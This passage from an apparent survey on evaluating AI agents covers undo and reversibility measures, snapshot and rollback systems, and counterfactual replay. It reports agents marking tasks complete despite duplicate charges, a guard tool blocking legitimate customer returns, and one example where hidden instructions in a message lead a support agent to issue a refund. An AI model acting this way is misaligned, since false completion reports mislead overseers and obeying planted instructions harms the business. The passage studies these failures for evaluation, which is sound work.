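ρ = (tools with no effect or an exact inverse) / (all tools available)

Because ρ counts an agent's tools and not how often the agent uses them, it doesn't support their inference that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. An agent with one tool for reading files and one for making payments has a ρ of 0.5, but it may read fifty files and make a single payment.

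In their experiment on simulated planning tasks, the user changed the instructions just after the agent's first action that it could not exactly undo. One method rolled back only as far as the first conflicting action and compensated for it. Another undid what it could and started again. The two scored about the same for quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), but the first discarded 0.78 actions per run and the second 11.41. An agent that carried on under the new instructions scored 2.78.

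### The class depends on circumstances

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A tool's name doesn't show whether these conditions are met. Overwriting a file may be irreversible unless the harness saved a copy first. Deleting a chat message undoes sending it only if nobody has read it.

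Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight. The airline refunds the full price for 24 hours, charges a fee after that, and refunds nothing once the plane has left. Kang and colleagues' program checks such limits when the agent is about to act, but in a persistent evaluation somebody may notice the mistake much later. It makes sense to record the action's class at both times. An agent that reviews its bookings every evening will then show a clear advantage over one that never reviews them.

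Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four trials, while a merge removed only the agent's edit. In a Git project, the usual undo command removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

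In the most awkward case for an evaluator, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a diff against that state would have shown a perfect repair even though the new row was gone. The right comparison is with the state that would have existed if the agent had never made the mistake and everyone else had done the same work.

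Labels are also hard to agree on. In a review of 148 tools, 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the scheme's draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved suggestions from an AI model, so this doesn't measure agreement between independent people. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

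### Penalties for closing off options

The question of what to compare with is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, but still let it break eggs for an omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

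total reward = r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets how heavily disruption is penalized. The agent should cause a disruption only when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. For example, it may break eggs to make a good enough omelette, but it shouldn't break a vase to make its walk slightly shorter.

The choice of baseline can produce strange behaviour. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If s′ is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened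 if it had skipped only that action, and they run both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

Their distance measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where S is the set of all possible states and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can.

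A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this by raising the penalty with each broken vase, but each increase is smaller than the last. A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 for breaking two and 0.875 for breaking all three. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds only about another 0.5 in total, so an agent that has already done some damage receives little extra penalty for doing more.

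Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a second policy to return the environment to its starting state. Before each action, the system estimates how well this reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails repeatedly, the system has to call for a "hard reset" from outside. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A persistent evaluation could similarly count how often somebody else had to repair what the agent couldn't.

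Neither method transfers directly to office work. Relative reachability requires a sum over every possible state, which is impossible to compute for a company's database, and a learned reset policy needs a lot of practice. Kang and colleagues replace both with a manually written list of which tools can undo which others.

### Adding up the losses in a plan

Kang and colleagues' program POLAR takes the tool calls an agent proposes and searches its list for a sequence of actions that would undo them. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the list author's confidence in that entry. An inverse with a limit scores w within that limit and 0 outside it. A compensating step scores w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the loss it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. If a call can't be reversed or compensated for, the search fails.

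The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

POLAR blocks the agent's call if this score is below 0.80. It also calculates a cumulative loss:

L(π) = Σ (1 − φ(u)) · ℓ(u)

Suppose the author is certain of every entry (w = 1) and each cancellation loses 10%. One cancellation then scores 0.9 and has a cumulative loss of (1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = 0.01. Ten cancellations also score 0.9, but their cumulative loss is 0.10. POLAR allows both because it uses cumulative loss only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed the blocking check. An agent could therefore accumulate any number of small losses without being blocked.

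The sum also differs from the total loss. With w = 1, each step contributes ℓ², so one loss of 20% adds 0.04, while two losses of 10% add 0.02 together. An evaluator who wants to know what the mistakes cost would need to add up the fees.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Average reward, which doesn't measure prevented harm, rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. The largest gains were for the weaker models in airline tasks. In retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. The researchers also ran the airline tasks on one model with every class switched off except exact inverses. The airline list has no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The airline gains may therefore come from the agent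 making fewer changes, rather than from POLAR's analysis of what the agent could undo.

### A payment without a confirmation

To repair a mistake, an agent has to know what its action did. *UndoBench* withholds this information by dropping the acknowledgement of a request, so the agent sees only an error and can't tell whether the request arrived. Trying again can charge a customer twice if the first request went through, and giving up may let the customer's subscription lapse if it didn't.

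The benchmark runs each workflow in pairs with the same seed, once normally and once with the fault. For pair i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run succeeds and Fᵢ be 1 if the run with the fault succeeds, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

conditional recovery success = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

A run succeeds only if every required effect happens exactly once. If an agent completes 80 of 100 workflows without the fault and 36 of those 80 when the fault occurs, its conditional recovery success is 45%. This measure excludes the other 20 workflows because failures on them may have nothing to do with the fault.

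The main study covered 2,880 pairs from 12 workflows and used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but conditional recovery success was 46.7%. With naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times regardless of the error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

The overall recovery figure could have been much higher or lower with the same models but different services. Naive retry gave usable results for 11 workflows. Recovery was 0% in five of them, where the service carried out every request it received, and 100% in three others, where a repeated request did no harm.

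The reversibility class does not predict recovery here. Of the two irreversible workflows, one paged an engineer and had 0% recovery. The other sent notifications through a service that ignores repeats, so its action was safe to repeat even though it could not be undone, and it had 100% recovery.

An extension with two commercial models gave worse results. Under naive retry, conditional recovery success was 21.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 21.9% for GLM-5.2, with duplicates in 65.6% and 51.3% of trials respectively. The researchers then varied how many of the twelve services recognised idempotency keys, which are identifiers attached to requests so that a service can recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. The two models recovered in 33.2% of cases when only some services recognised the keys, and in 97.2%, with no duplicates, when all of them did.

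The timing of the fault matters as well. On four workflows, the researchers compared naive retry with a method that first checks whether the change has happened:

| When the fault occurs | Naive retry | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, confirmation lost | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Faults partway through an operation are the hardest to recover from because the state matches neither the old version nor the new one. In one workflow, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the recovery method had no action for removing it.

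*UndoBench* is narrower than its name suggests because its main comparison leaves out compensating actions, such as refunds. It measures whether agents avoid charging a customer twice, not whether they refund a duplicate charge. Every fault in the main study also occurred after the change had gone through, so an agent could do well by never retrying. In a later test, the checking method could not observe the outcome of seven workflows. It stopped without retrying and received full scores on all seven. If the payments had failed, the same behaviour would have left customers without their subscriptions.

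### Models that check before they retry

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses LIMBO, a set of six simulated services. When a request times out, the service may already have carried it out, may do so a little later, or may never do so. The timeout can look the same in all three situations. Always retrying and never retrying both fail in some cases.

Nine recent models, which chose their own response in the basic setup, did much better than *UndoBench* would suggest. When the agent could look up what had happened, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases with a lost acknowledgement, and weaker models in 18%. However, the models were instructed to perform every action exactly once, and the weaker models produced more duplicates without that instruction. *UndoBench*'s high duplication rates therefore seem to reflect its retry rule more than what a strong model would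 choose to do.

Checking does not always prevent duplicates, however. The strongest models duplicated a request in 56% of cases when the original was still in transit, and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice. Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests unless the agent knows the longest possible delay, because a slow request looks exactly like a lost one until it takes effect. An agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the task, so it will also resend a slow one, and both copies will take effect. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted idempotency keys.

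Agents rarely detected the duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed. An agent won't refund a second charge it hasn't detected, so repair depends on someone else checking the records.

Agents are better at recovering from errors they can see. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that they recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop tasks and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks, typically within two steps. However, an agent can get back on track with its task and still leave unwanted changes behind. For example, it might change an option on the wrong settings page, then find the right page without changing the option back.

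### How to score a loss that nobody can undo

Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks, and every completed task is worth $10. Agent A fails ten tasks harmlessly. Agent B fails one, but in doing so deletes the only copy of a customer database, which costs the company $500,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 990 | 999 |
| Irreversible losses | 0 | 1 |
| Success rate | 99.0% | 99.9% |
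| Value of completed tasks | $9,900 | $9,990 |
| Value minus the loss | $9,900 | −$490,010 |

Agent B ranks first by success rate because the deleted database counts as only one failure among a thousand. Agent B's nine extra successes are worth $90, so the ranking should reverse if losing the database costs more than that.

One remedy is to fail any agent that causes an irreversible loss, so Agent B would fail the whole evaluation. This rule is simple, and no number of successes can offset the loss. But it treats losing a draft the same as losing a database, much as the simpler penalty treats one vase like a hundred. It also relies heavily on labels that people dispute. It needs an exception for irreversible actions the user asked for, such as sending an email, or no useful agent would pass.

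Putting a price on the loss, as in the last row of the table, shows how large it was. This works well for compensable mistakes, where a cancellation fee or a refund has a known cost. For a leaked medical record, the evaluator has to make up the number, and the ranking may depend on it. Pricing losses also lets an agent improve its score by causing damage, as long as the gain is worth more than the loss.

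A separate count avoids both problems but leaves the reader to weigh harm against performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, follow this approach and keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their safety score is

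safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This score can hide the same thing on a smaller scale. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also define separate measures of how often violations occur and how severe they are, and these do tell the two agents apart.

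Combining three ways of handling mistakes works best for a persistent evaluation. The evaluator can charge compensable mistakes at their actual cost and fail the agent outright only for a short list of outcomes fixed in advance, such as destroying the only copy of customer data. The evaluator should count all other irreversible harm separately and describe each case.

Evaluators need a separate entry for damage that the agent repaired. LIMBO grades the final state of a run separately from its history, so a double charge that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate. The customer was without the money until the refund, which may have taken an hour or a month. If evaluators also record when the damage began and when the agent repaired it, the results will distinguish an agent that corrects its mistakes the same day from one that waits until somebody complains.

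## Saving and restoring an environment partway through a run

If the harness crashes on day 200 of a simulated year, an evaluator with a snapshot from day 199 can resume from there instead of starting again from day 1. Snapshots also let the evaluator inspect the environment as it was just before an agent caused damage, return the environment to that point (a rollback), or start several separate continuations from it (a fork). These uses all require the restored environment to behave like the original, but an incomplete snapshot can make it behave differently without producing an error.

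### What a snapshot has to contain

Everything that can affect later events belongs in the snapshot, and all of it has to come from the same moment.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the snapshot omits it |
|---|---|
| Files | Reports and code from after the snapshot are still there |
| Memory of running programs | A program loses unsaved data, or still holds data from a later time |
| Databases | Orders placed after the snapshot are still on record |
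| Clocks | Deadlines have passed by the time the run resumes |
| Random-number generators | Different customers arrive than in the original run |
| Pending events | A refund request due on Friday never comes |
| The agent's context and notes | The agent knows about events that haven't happened yet |
| Outside services | A payment still stands, but the order it paid for is gone |

Suppose an agent runs a small stock-keeping program. At noon, the stock file and the program's memory both show 40 lamps. By three o'clock the agent has sold 15, and both show 25. The evaluator then restores the noon files but leaves the program running. The file shows 40 again, but the program still has 25 in memory and writes that number to the file the next time it saves. The recorded stock drops by 15 without a sale, and a state diff would count this as an unexplained change by the agent. Restoring only the program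 causes the opposite mismatch, with 40 lamps in memory and 25 in the file.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe a similar problem with a database. An agent loads data into Python, looks up the layout of the database's tables, and then tries several new layouts. Restoring only the database leaves Python with an outdated description of the tables. If the agent's Python process is copied but the database isn't, the copies all share one database, so any change one copy makes to the tables affects the others.

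Some agent software saves only the conversation, which misses the agent's effects on files and running programs. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that on command-line and code-repair tasks, recovery from the conversation alone was correct only 8% of the time, compared with 100% for their own system, which also restores files and programs. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, also saves state that is easy to forget, such as background jobs and the settings of the current session.

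### Clocks, random numbers and pending events

A simulator's date is a number and easy to save, but ordinary programs read the computer's own clock. If an evaluator restores Monday's snapshot on Thursday, login sessions may have expired, and jobs scheduled for Tuesday and Wednesday may all start at once. The simplest fix is to make every program in the environment get the time from the simulator.

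Virtual machines started from the same snapshot share any random seeds, secrets and identifiers created before it, so AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises programs to generate new ones after they start. But an evaluator comparing two continuations usually needs the same random numbers in both. A 2022 session at the Linux Plumbers Conference noted that Linux could reseed its own random number generator after a machine was cloned, but generators inside other programs stayed identical across the clones. After a restore, one program may therefore repeat its earlier random numbers while another gets new ones.

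To control randomness, the evaluator can draw every simulated event from random number generators whose state is saved in the snapshot. If the continuations should be independent, the evaluator can then give each fork a new seed.

Pending events include refund requests the simulator has scheduled, undelivered messages, and actions the model has chosen but the harness has not carried out. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that runs agents and saves messages and pending actions with each snapshot. When it creates a fork, it discards the model's pending actions so that the two copies cannot both carry out the same one. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent may also repeat an outside action it had already completed. *Agent libOS* keeps its record of outside effects during a restore, which would help an evaluator spot such repeats.

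### Four ways to save state

A copy-on-write filesystem takes a snapshot by recording which blocks of data are in use, without copying the files. When the agent changes a file, the filesystem writes the new data to fresh blocks and keeps the old ones, so a rollback only has to switch back to them. A snapshot takes about as long for a huge folder as for a small one. A tool from Ang, Huang and colleagues saved files in 66 milliseconds regardless of their size, while saving 2 GB with ordinary containers took 11.21 seconds. The filesystem in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) also creates copies in constant time, and it doesn't need administrator rights.

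CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves a running program by stopping it and any processes it has started, then writing their memory, network connections and list of open files to disk. It restores them by recreating the processes with their original process IDs and loading the memory back.

CRIU doesn't save the files themselves, so the evaluator has to restore them first, from a snapshot that matches the process checkpoint. According to the CRIU manual published by Debian, a program left running after a checkpoint can delete files or change its connections, and a later restore may then fail. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* also lists programs that CRIU can't save, including those that use most hardware devices, those running under a debugger, and desktop programs connected to a real display server, which holds part of their state.

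Saving a whole virtual machine is often simpler. The software that runs the machine pauses it, saves its memory and disk, and lets it continue. The evaluator doesn't need to know which programs are running inside, because the snapshot includes the operating system. However, the snapshot is larger and usually slower. Network connections may also need to be reopened after a restore, because the snapshot doesn't include the computer at the other end.

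Databases offer their own ways of making copies. The simplest is to export all the data and import it into a new database, but this becomes slow and takes up a lot of space as the data grows. PostgreSQL 18 can make a copy-on-write clone, but only after every program has disconnected from the original. Neon, a version of PostgreSQL that supports branches, keeps a log of all changes. A new branch marks a position in that log, and Neon rebuilds the data from there when a program reads it. Dolt stores the database as a tree of data chunks, so a new branch is only a pointer to the top of the tree.

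*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads, however, were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Part of Neon's delay came from the network, because the tests used Neon's hosted service but ran Dolt locally. No system completed all five workloads within two hours, but some workloads create a thousand branches. An evaluator who saves a simulated year once a week needs only 52 snapshots, so an ordinary PostgreSQL clone may be good enough.

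### DeltaBox and the cost of saving often

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, compare what different methods save and how long they take:

| Method | Saves files | Saves running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | yes | no | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Full copy of a folder | yes | no | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Docker image and restart | yes | no | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
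| Btrfs or LVM (copy-on-write storage) | yes | no | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine | no | yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | yes | yes | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | yes | yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | yes | yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Dong and colleagues list Firecracker as not saving files because its disk needs a separate snapshot. AWS's service, which is built on Firecracker, saves both memory and disk. CubeSandbox and E2B, two sandboxes for agents, save the whole virtual machine. The figures for CubeSandbox, E2B and DeltaBox are averages from recorded coding runs.

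DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the recorded runs, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. A rollback switches back to the old layers.

To save a program, DeltaBox creates a duplicate process and freezes it. The two processes share memory until one of them changes it, so creating the duplicate takes only about 9 milliseconds. To restore the program, DeltaBox duplicates the frozen process, which takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, including the time to switch files. It also makes a CRIU checkpoint in the background. If it has deleted the frozen process to free memory, restoring from that checkpoint takes 9.29 milliseconds.

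DeltaBox saves the environment while the model is choosing its next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the save. Over 12 recorded coding runs, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the running time. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

Part of this advantage comes from saving less. DeltaBox saves only the agent's processes and task folder inside a virtual machine, so a rollback doesn't restore the machine's operating system or any other files. If an agent edits a system-wide settings file, the edit remains after the rollback and can affect every other branch.

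Many persistent evaluations don't need this speed. Saving once per simulated day for a year with E2B would take about six and a half minutes in total, which is little compared with the hours of model calls. In a run of 6,000 messages, such as the longest on Vending-Bench 2, saving after every message would take about 1 hour 47 minutes with E2B and about a minute with DeltaBox. Fast snapshots therefore matter mainly to evaluators who want to return to any action.

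### Planarian and outside services

None of these sandboxes can roll back a database on somebody else's server. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining local snapshots with recorded compensating actions. All the agent's requests to a service go through a proxy, a program that passes them on and logs how to undo them.

The prototype handles changes to SQL databases. When the agent requests a change, the proxy copies the rows the change will affect, makes the change, and then records the identifiers of the affected rows. The database carries out all three steps or none. The proxy can later restore the old values of changed or deleted rows and remove rows that the agent added.

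To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current requests to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It saves the programs with CRIU and the files with ZFS, a copy-on-write filesystem. It records its position in the log of service requests, then resumes the sandbox. If any step fails, Planarian treats the snapshot as invalid.

To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes every service request made since the snapshot, and restores the files and programs. It has to undo the requests from newest to oldest. Suppose the agent raised a price from $10 to $12 and then to $15. Undoing the second change sets the price back to $12, and undoing the first then sets it back to $10. In the opposite order, the price would end up at $12.

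A fork copies the sandbox but not the outside database. If both sandboxes could write to that database, each would alter the other's data. Planarian therefore cuts the new sandbox off from the database unless the database can create its own branches, as Neon and Dolt can.

Planarian added little running time in three tests based on recorded tool calls from GPT-5.6 Luna. On nine system-administration tasks, saving after every tool call added 1%, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 build and configuration tasks, it added under 3%, compared with 59% for full snapshots. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian restored both the sandbox and the database, it added 3%. Planarian does much of its saving while the harness waits for the model, so the overhead would probably be higher with a faster model.

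Planarian can't undo many outside effects, so it rejects requests that would cause them before they reach the service. This protects users but hinders evaluation. If an agent tries to email a confidential file to a stranger, the evaluator wants to see what happens next, which a simulated email service inside the sandbox would allow.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see, so a rollback can erase a colleague's later edits, as restoring a saved file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Even a successful undo may leave some of the environment changed. For example, removing an order the agent added doesn't usually reset the counter that numbers new orders, so the next order may get a different number than it did in the original run.

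Planarian deliberately keeps the agent's context after a rollback and adds a description of the restored state and earlier attempts. This helps an agent that is searching for a better plan. In a Mario game, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as much as one without snapshots. But an evaluator who wants to rerun day 29 usually needs the agent to know only what it knew then, so the harness has to restore the agent's context and notes along with the environment.

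### Checking a restored environment

In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) save environments partway through tasks to train agents that use graphical interfaces. They combine CRIU with Podman, a program that runs containers and saves their changed files. They save between the agent's actions and restore the agent's context along with the environment. During a restore, they close old network connections so that each copy can open its own. A restore took about 3 seconds, while repeating ten earlier actions took 11 to 16.

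Chai and colleagues check that a restored environment is ready by testing whether its software responds and whether they can take a screenshot. They also compare what the agent sees, and how the grader scores the task, before and after the restore. They stress that these checks can reveal a failed restore but can't prove that the original and restored states are fully equivalent. The two environments may still develop differently, especially if they involve background events or outside services.

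In mathematical terms, the comparison tests whether the original state s and the restored state s′ give the same observation O and the same grade G:

O(s) = O(s′) and G(s) = G(s′)

Full equivalence requires the same probabilities for everything the agent could observe later, whatever actions it takes:

P(o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the later actions and o₁ to oₙ are the resulting observations. In the lamp example, the restored file shows 40, so the mistake would not be visible in a screenshot of the file or to a grader that reads it. It appears only when the program saves again.

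An evaluator can't test every sequence of actions, but can rehearse a few by taking a snapshot, running a fixed script, restoring the snapshot and running the script again. The script should make a running program save a file, add a database row, draw some random numbers and move the clock past a scheduled event. If the two runs produce different state diffs, the snapshot is probably missing something. Some differences are harmless, though. CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists process start times and socket identifiers among the values that change after a restore, and these matter only if a program depends on them.

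Taking a snapshot can also affect the run. In the Mario test, Planarian saved one agent's game after every step, but the agent couldn't roll back. It still scored higher than an agent without snapshots. Guo and colleagues included this comparison because saving may change the timing of the game's frames. An evaluator can check for such effects by doing some runs without snapshots.

### An order of work for evaluators

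The first step is to list every system the agent can change and move as many as possible into the sandbox. Copies of office software, like those in Agent-Diff, are much easier to restore than real accounts. If the simulator can write its entire state to a file, including the date, pending events and random-number generators, the evaluator can restart it from that file and may not need to save its memory with CRIU. If other programs hold important data only in memory, a virtual-machine snapshot is the safest starting point, and faster methods are worth setting up only if saving takes too long.

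The best time to save is between the agent's actions, when no request is in progress. One snapshot per simulated day or week is enough for many purposes, with extra ones before actions that are hard to undo. Saving after every turn is often wasteful, since Wu and colleagues found that more than 75% of turns changed nothing needed for recovery.

Existing evaluation software can help runs recover from crashes. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a run every few turns. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* describes a system that saves the transcript and any files the evaluator lists. Both need an agent that supports checkpoints. Saving the transcript and listed files is not enough if a task depends on running programs or outside services.

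The evaluator should list everything that the snapshots can't restore, such as emails to real people, payments and changes to real accounts. Each entry should include the time of the action and any available compensating action. For example, if an agent emailed a real customer on day 12, rolling the environment back to day 10 doesn't make the customer forget the message, so the evaluator can't treat the new run as a fresh attempt with that customer.

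## Replaying a run to find which decision caused a later loss

Suppose an agent ends a simulated quarter $5,000 down, and the evaluator wants to know why. The log holds thousands of actions. Some apparent mistakes cost nothing, and the decision that caused the loss may look ordinary. With snapshots of the simulation, the evaluator can return to a decision, change it, and rerun from there to see how much of the loss disappears.

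### Three kinds of replay

"Replay" can refer to three procedures. In the simplest, a person or a model reads the log of the run and names the step that seems to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A reader may blame the refund call, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

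Benchmarks for finding the decisive step by reading a run usually compare the step a method names with a label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matches the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, this rule did about as well as chance.

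An evaluator can also re-execute the recorded actions in order, without calling the model. This rebuilds the state at any chosen step and tests whether the environment responds the same way each time. Replay can fail when timing matters, and Chai and colleagues warn that slow-loading pages and animations can make a graphical interface differ from the recording. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) check that every observation matches the recording byte for byte before they change anything.

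Checking that a replay is accurate requires comparing it with the original run, not only with other replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored multiple copies of 24 states from snapshots, in an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. The copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when 5% of calls failed and in 20 states when 20% failed. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades never differed, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

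Only the third procedure, changing one decision and continuing the run from there, estimates how much the decision contributed to the loss. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses it to look for single steps whose replacement turns a failure into a success. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses the difference between the final results with and without the change as a training signal for coding agents.

### The effect of one decision

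Let s be the saved state, a the agent's original action, a′ the alternative and R the later outcome, such as final profit. Let π be the policy that makes all decisions after the branch, the point where the two continuations separate. The estimated effect of choosing a′ is

effect = E[R | s, a′, π] − E[R | s, a, π]

where E is the average over repeated continuations. The second term is not the recorded result. Agents' outputs vary, so a run that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed.

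Canale and Soulis measured how often a failed run succeeds when it is restarted without changing the agent's action. They used 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated back office that handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. When the researchers restarted the runs at a random step with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a useless suggestion would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

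The control also has to start at the same step as the alternative. When replayed from their first irreversible action, the same runs recovered only 3.5% of the time, partly because Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that rarely recovered from that point. After subtracting the control's success rate, the best proposals, from Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

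In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer failed the final check. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43 of 44, which raised success from 1 in 5 continuations to 4 or 5 in 5. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised success from 0 to 3 in 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and success fell from 3 in 5 to 0. One failure can therefore have several valid repairs, and a plausible correction can make success less likely. These figures are rough because each comes from only five continuations. If the true success rate were 50% both with and without a change, the difference between the two measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points.

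### Who decides after the branch

The estimated cost of a decision can depend heavily on the policy π that continues the run after it. Suppose an agent forgets to reorder lamps on day 10, and the shop loses $100 of sales a day until somebody reorders them. If π checks the stock every morning, the mistake costs $100. If it checks once a week, the mistake may cost $700. If it never checks, the mistake costs $8,000 by day 90.

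To find out how much a mistake contributed to a particular agent's loss, the evaluator should correct the mistake and let the same agent continue from there. A fixed reference policy is better for comparing decisions by different agents, because the same policy then takes over after each decision. Repeating the recorded later actions often makes no sense after a change, even though it seems neutral. For example, the agent would still place an emergency order that the correction had made unnecessary.

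When the same agent continues from a branch, it makes every later decision afresh, which can put the blame on the wrong step. Suppose the real mistake is at step 5, where the agent goes wrong half the time. If the evaluator branches at step 2, which is irrelevant to the failure, the agent gets a second chance at step 5 and half the continuations succeed. Step 2 then seems to matter when the evaluator compares these continuations with the recorded failure. Comparing them with a control branched from the same step removes the problem, because both branches get the second chance. Shah compares with the recorded run, and so picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, since deciding again after that step no longer prevents the failure.

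The evaluator can also keep the environment fixed and change only what the agent remembers. For instance, correcting a false note shows how much of a later loss came from the note. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a corrected history may not fit an environment that the mistake has already damaged. The history might then mention an order that nobody placed. To measure the full effect of such a mistake, the evaluator has to branch the run from a point before it happened.

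### Giving both branches the same luck

A busy week or a cancelled delivery can move profit by more than the decision under study. The comparison is more precise if both branches face the same random events. For final profits X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when X and Y tend to be high or low together. Suppose each profit has a standard deviation of $3,000. With independent events the covariance is zero, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,000²), or about $4,240. If shared events produce a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to √(2 × 3,000² × 0.1), or about $1,340. To estimate the average effect with a standard error of $300, the evaluator needs 200 independent pairs but only 20 pairs with shared events.

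If all events draw from one shared list of random numbers, the changed decision can shift every later draw, even when both branches start with the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic in which vaccinating one person can change whether another falls ill, purely because of such a shift. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) notes that paired simulations with a single generator quickly lose their covariance after they first differ.

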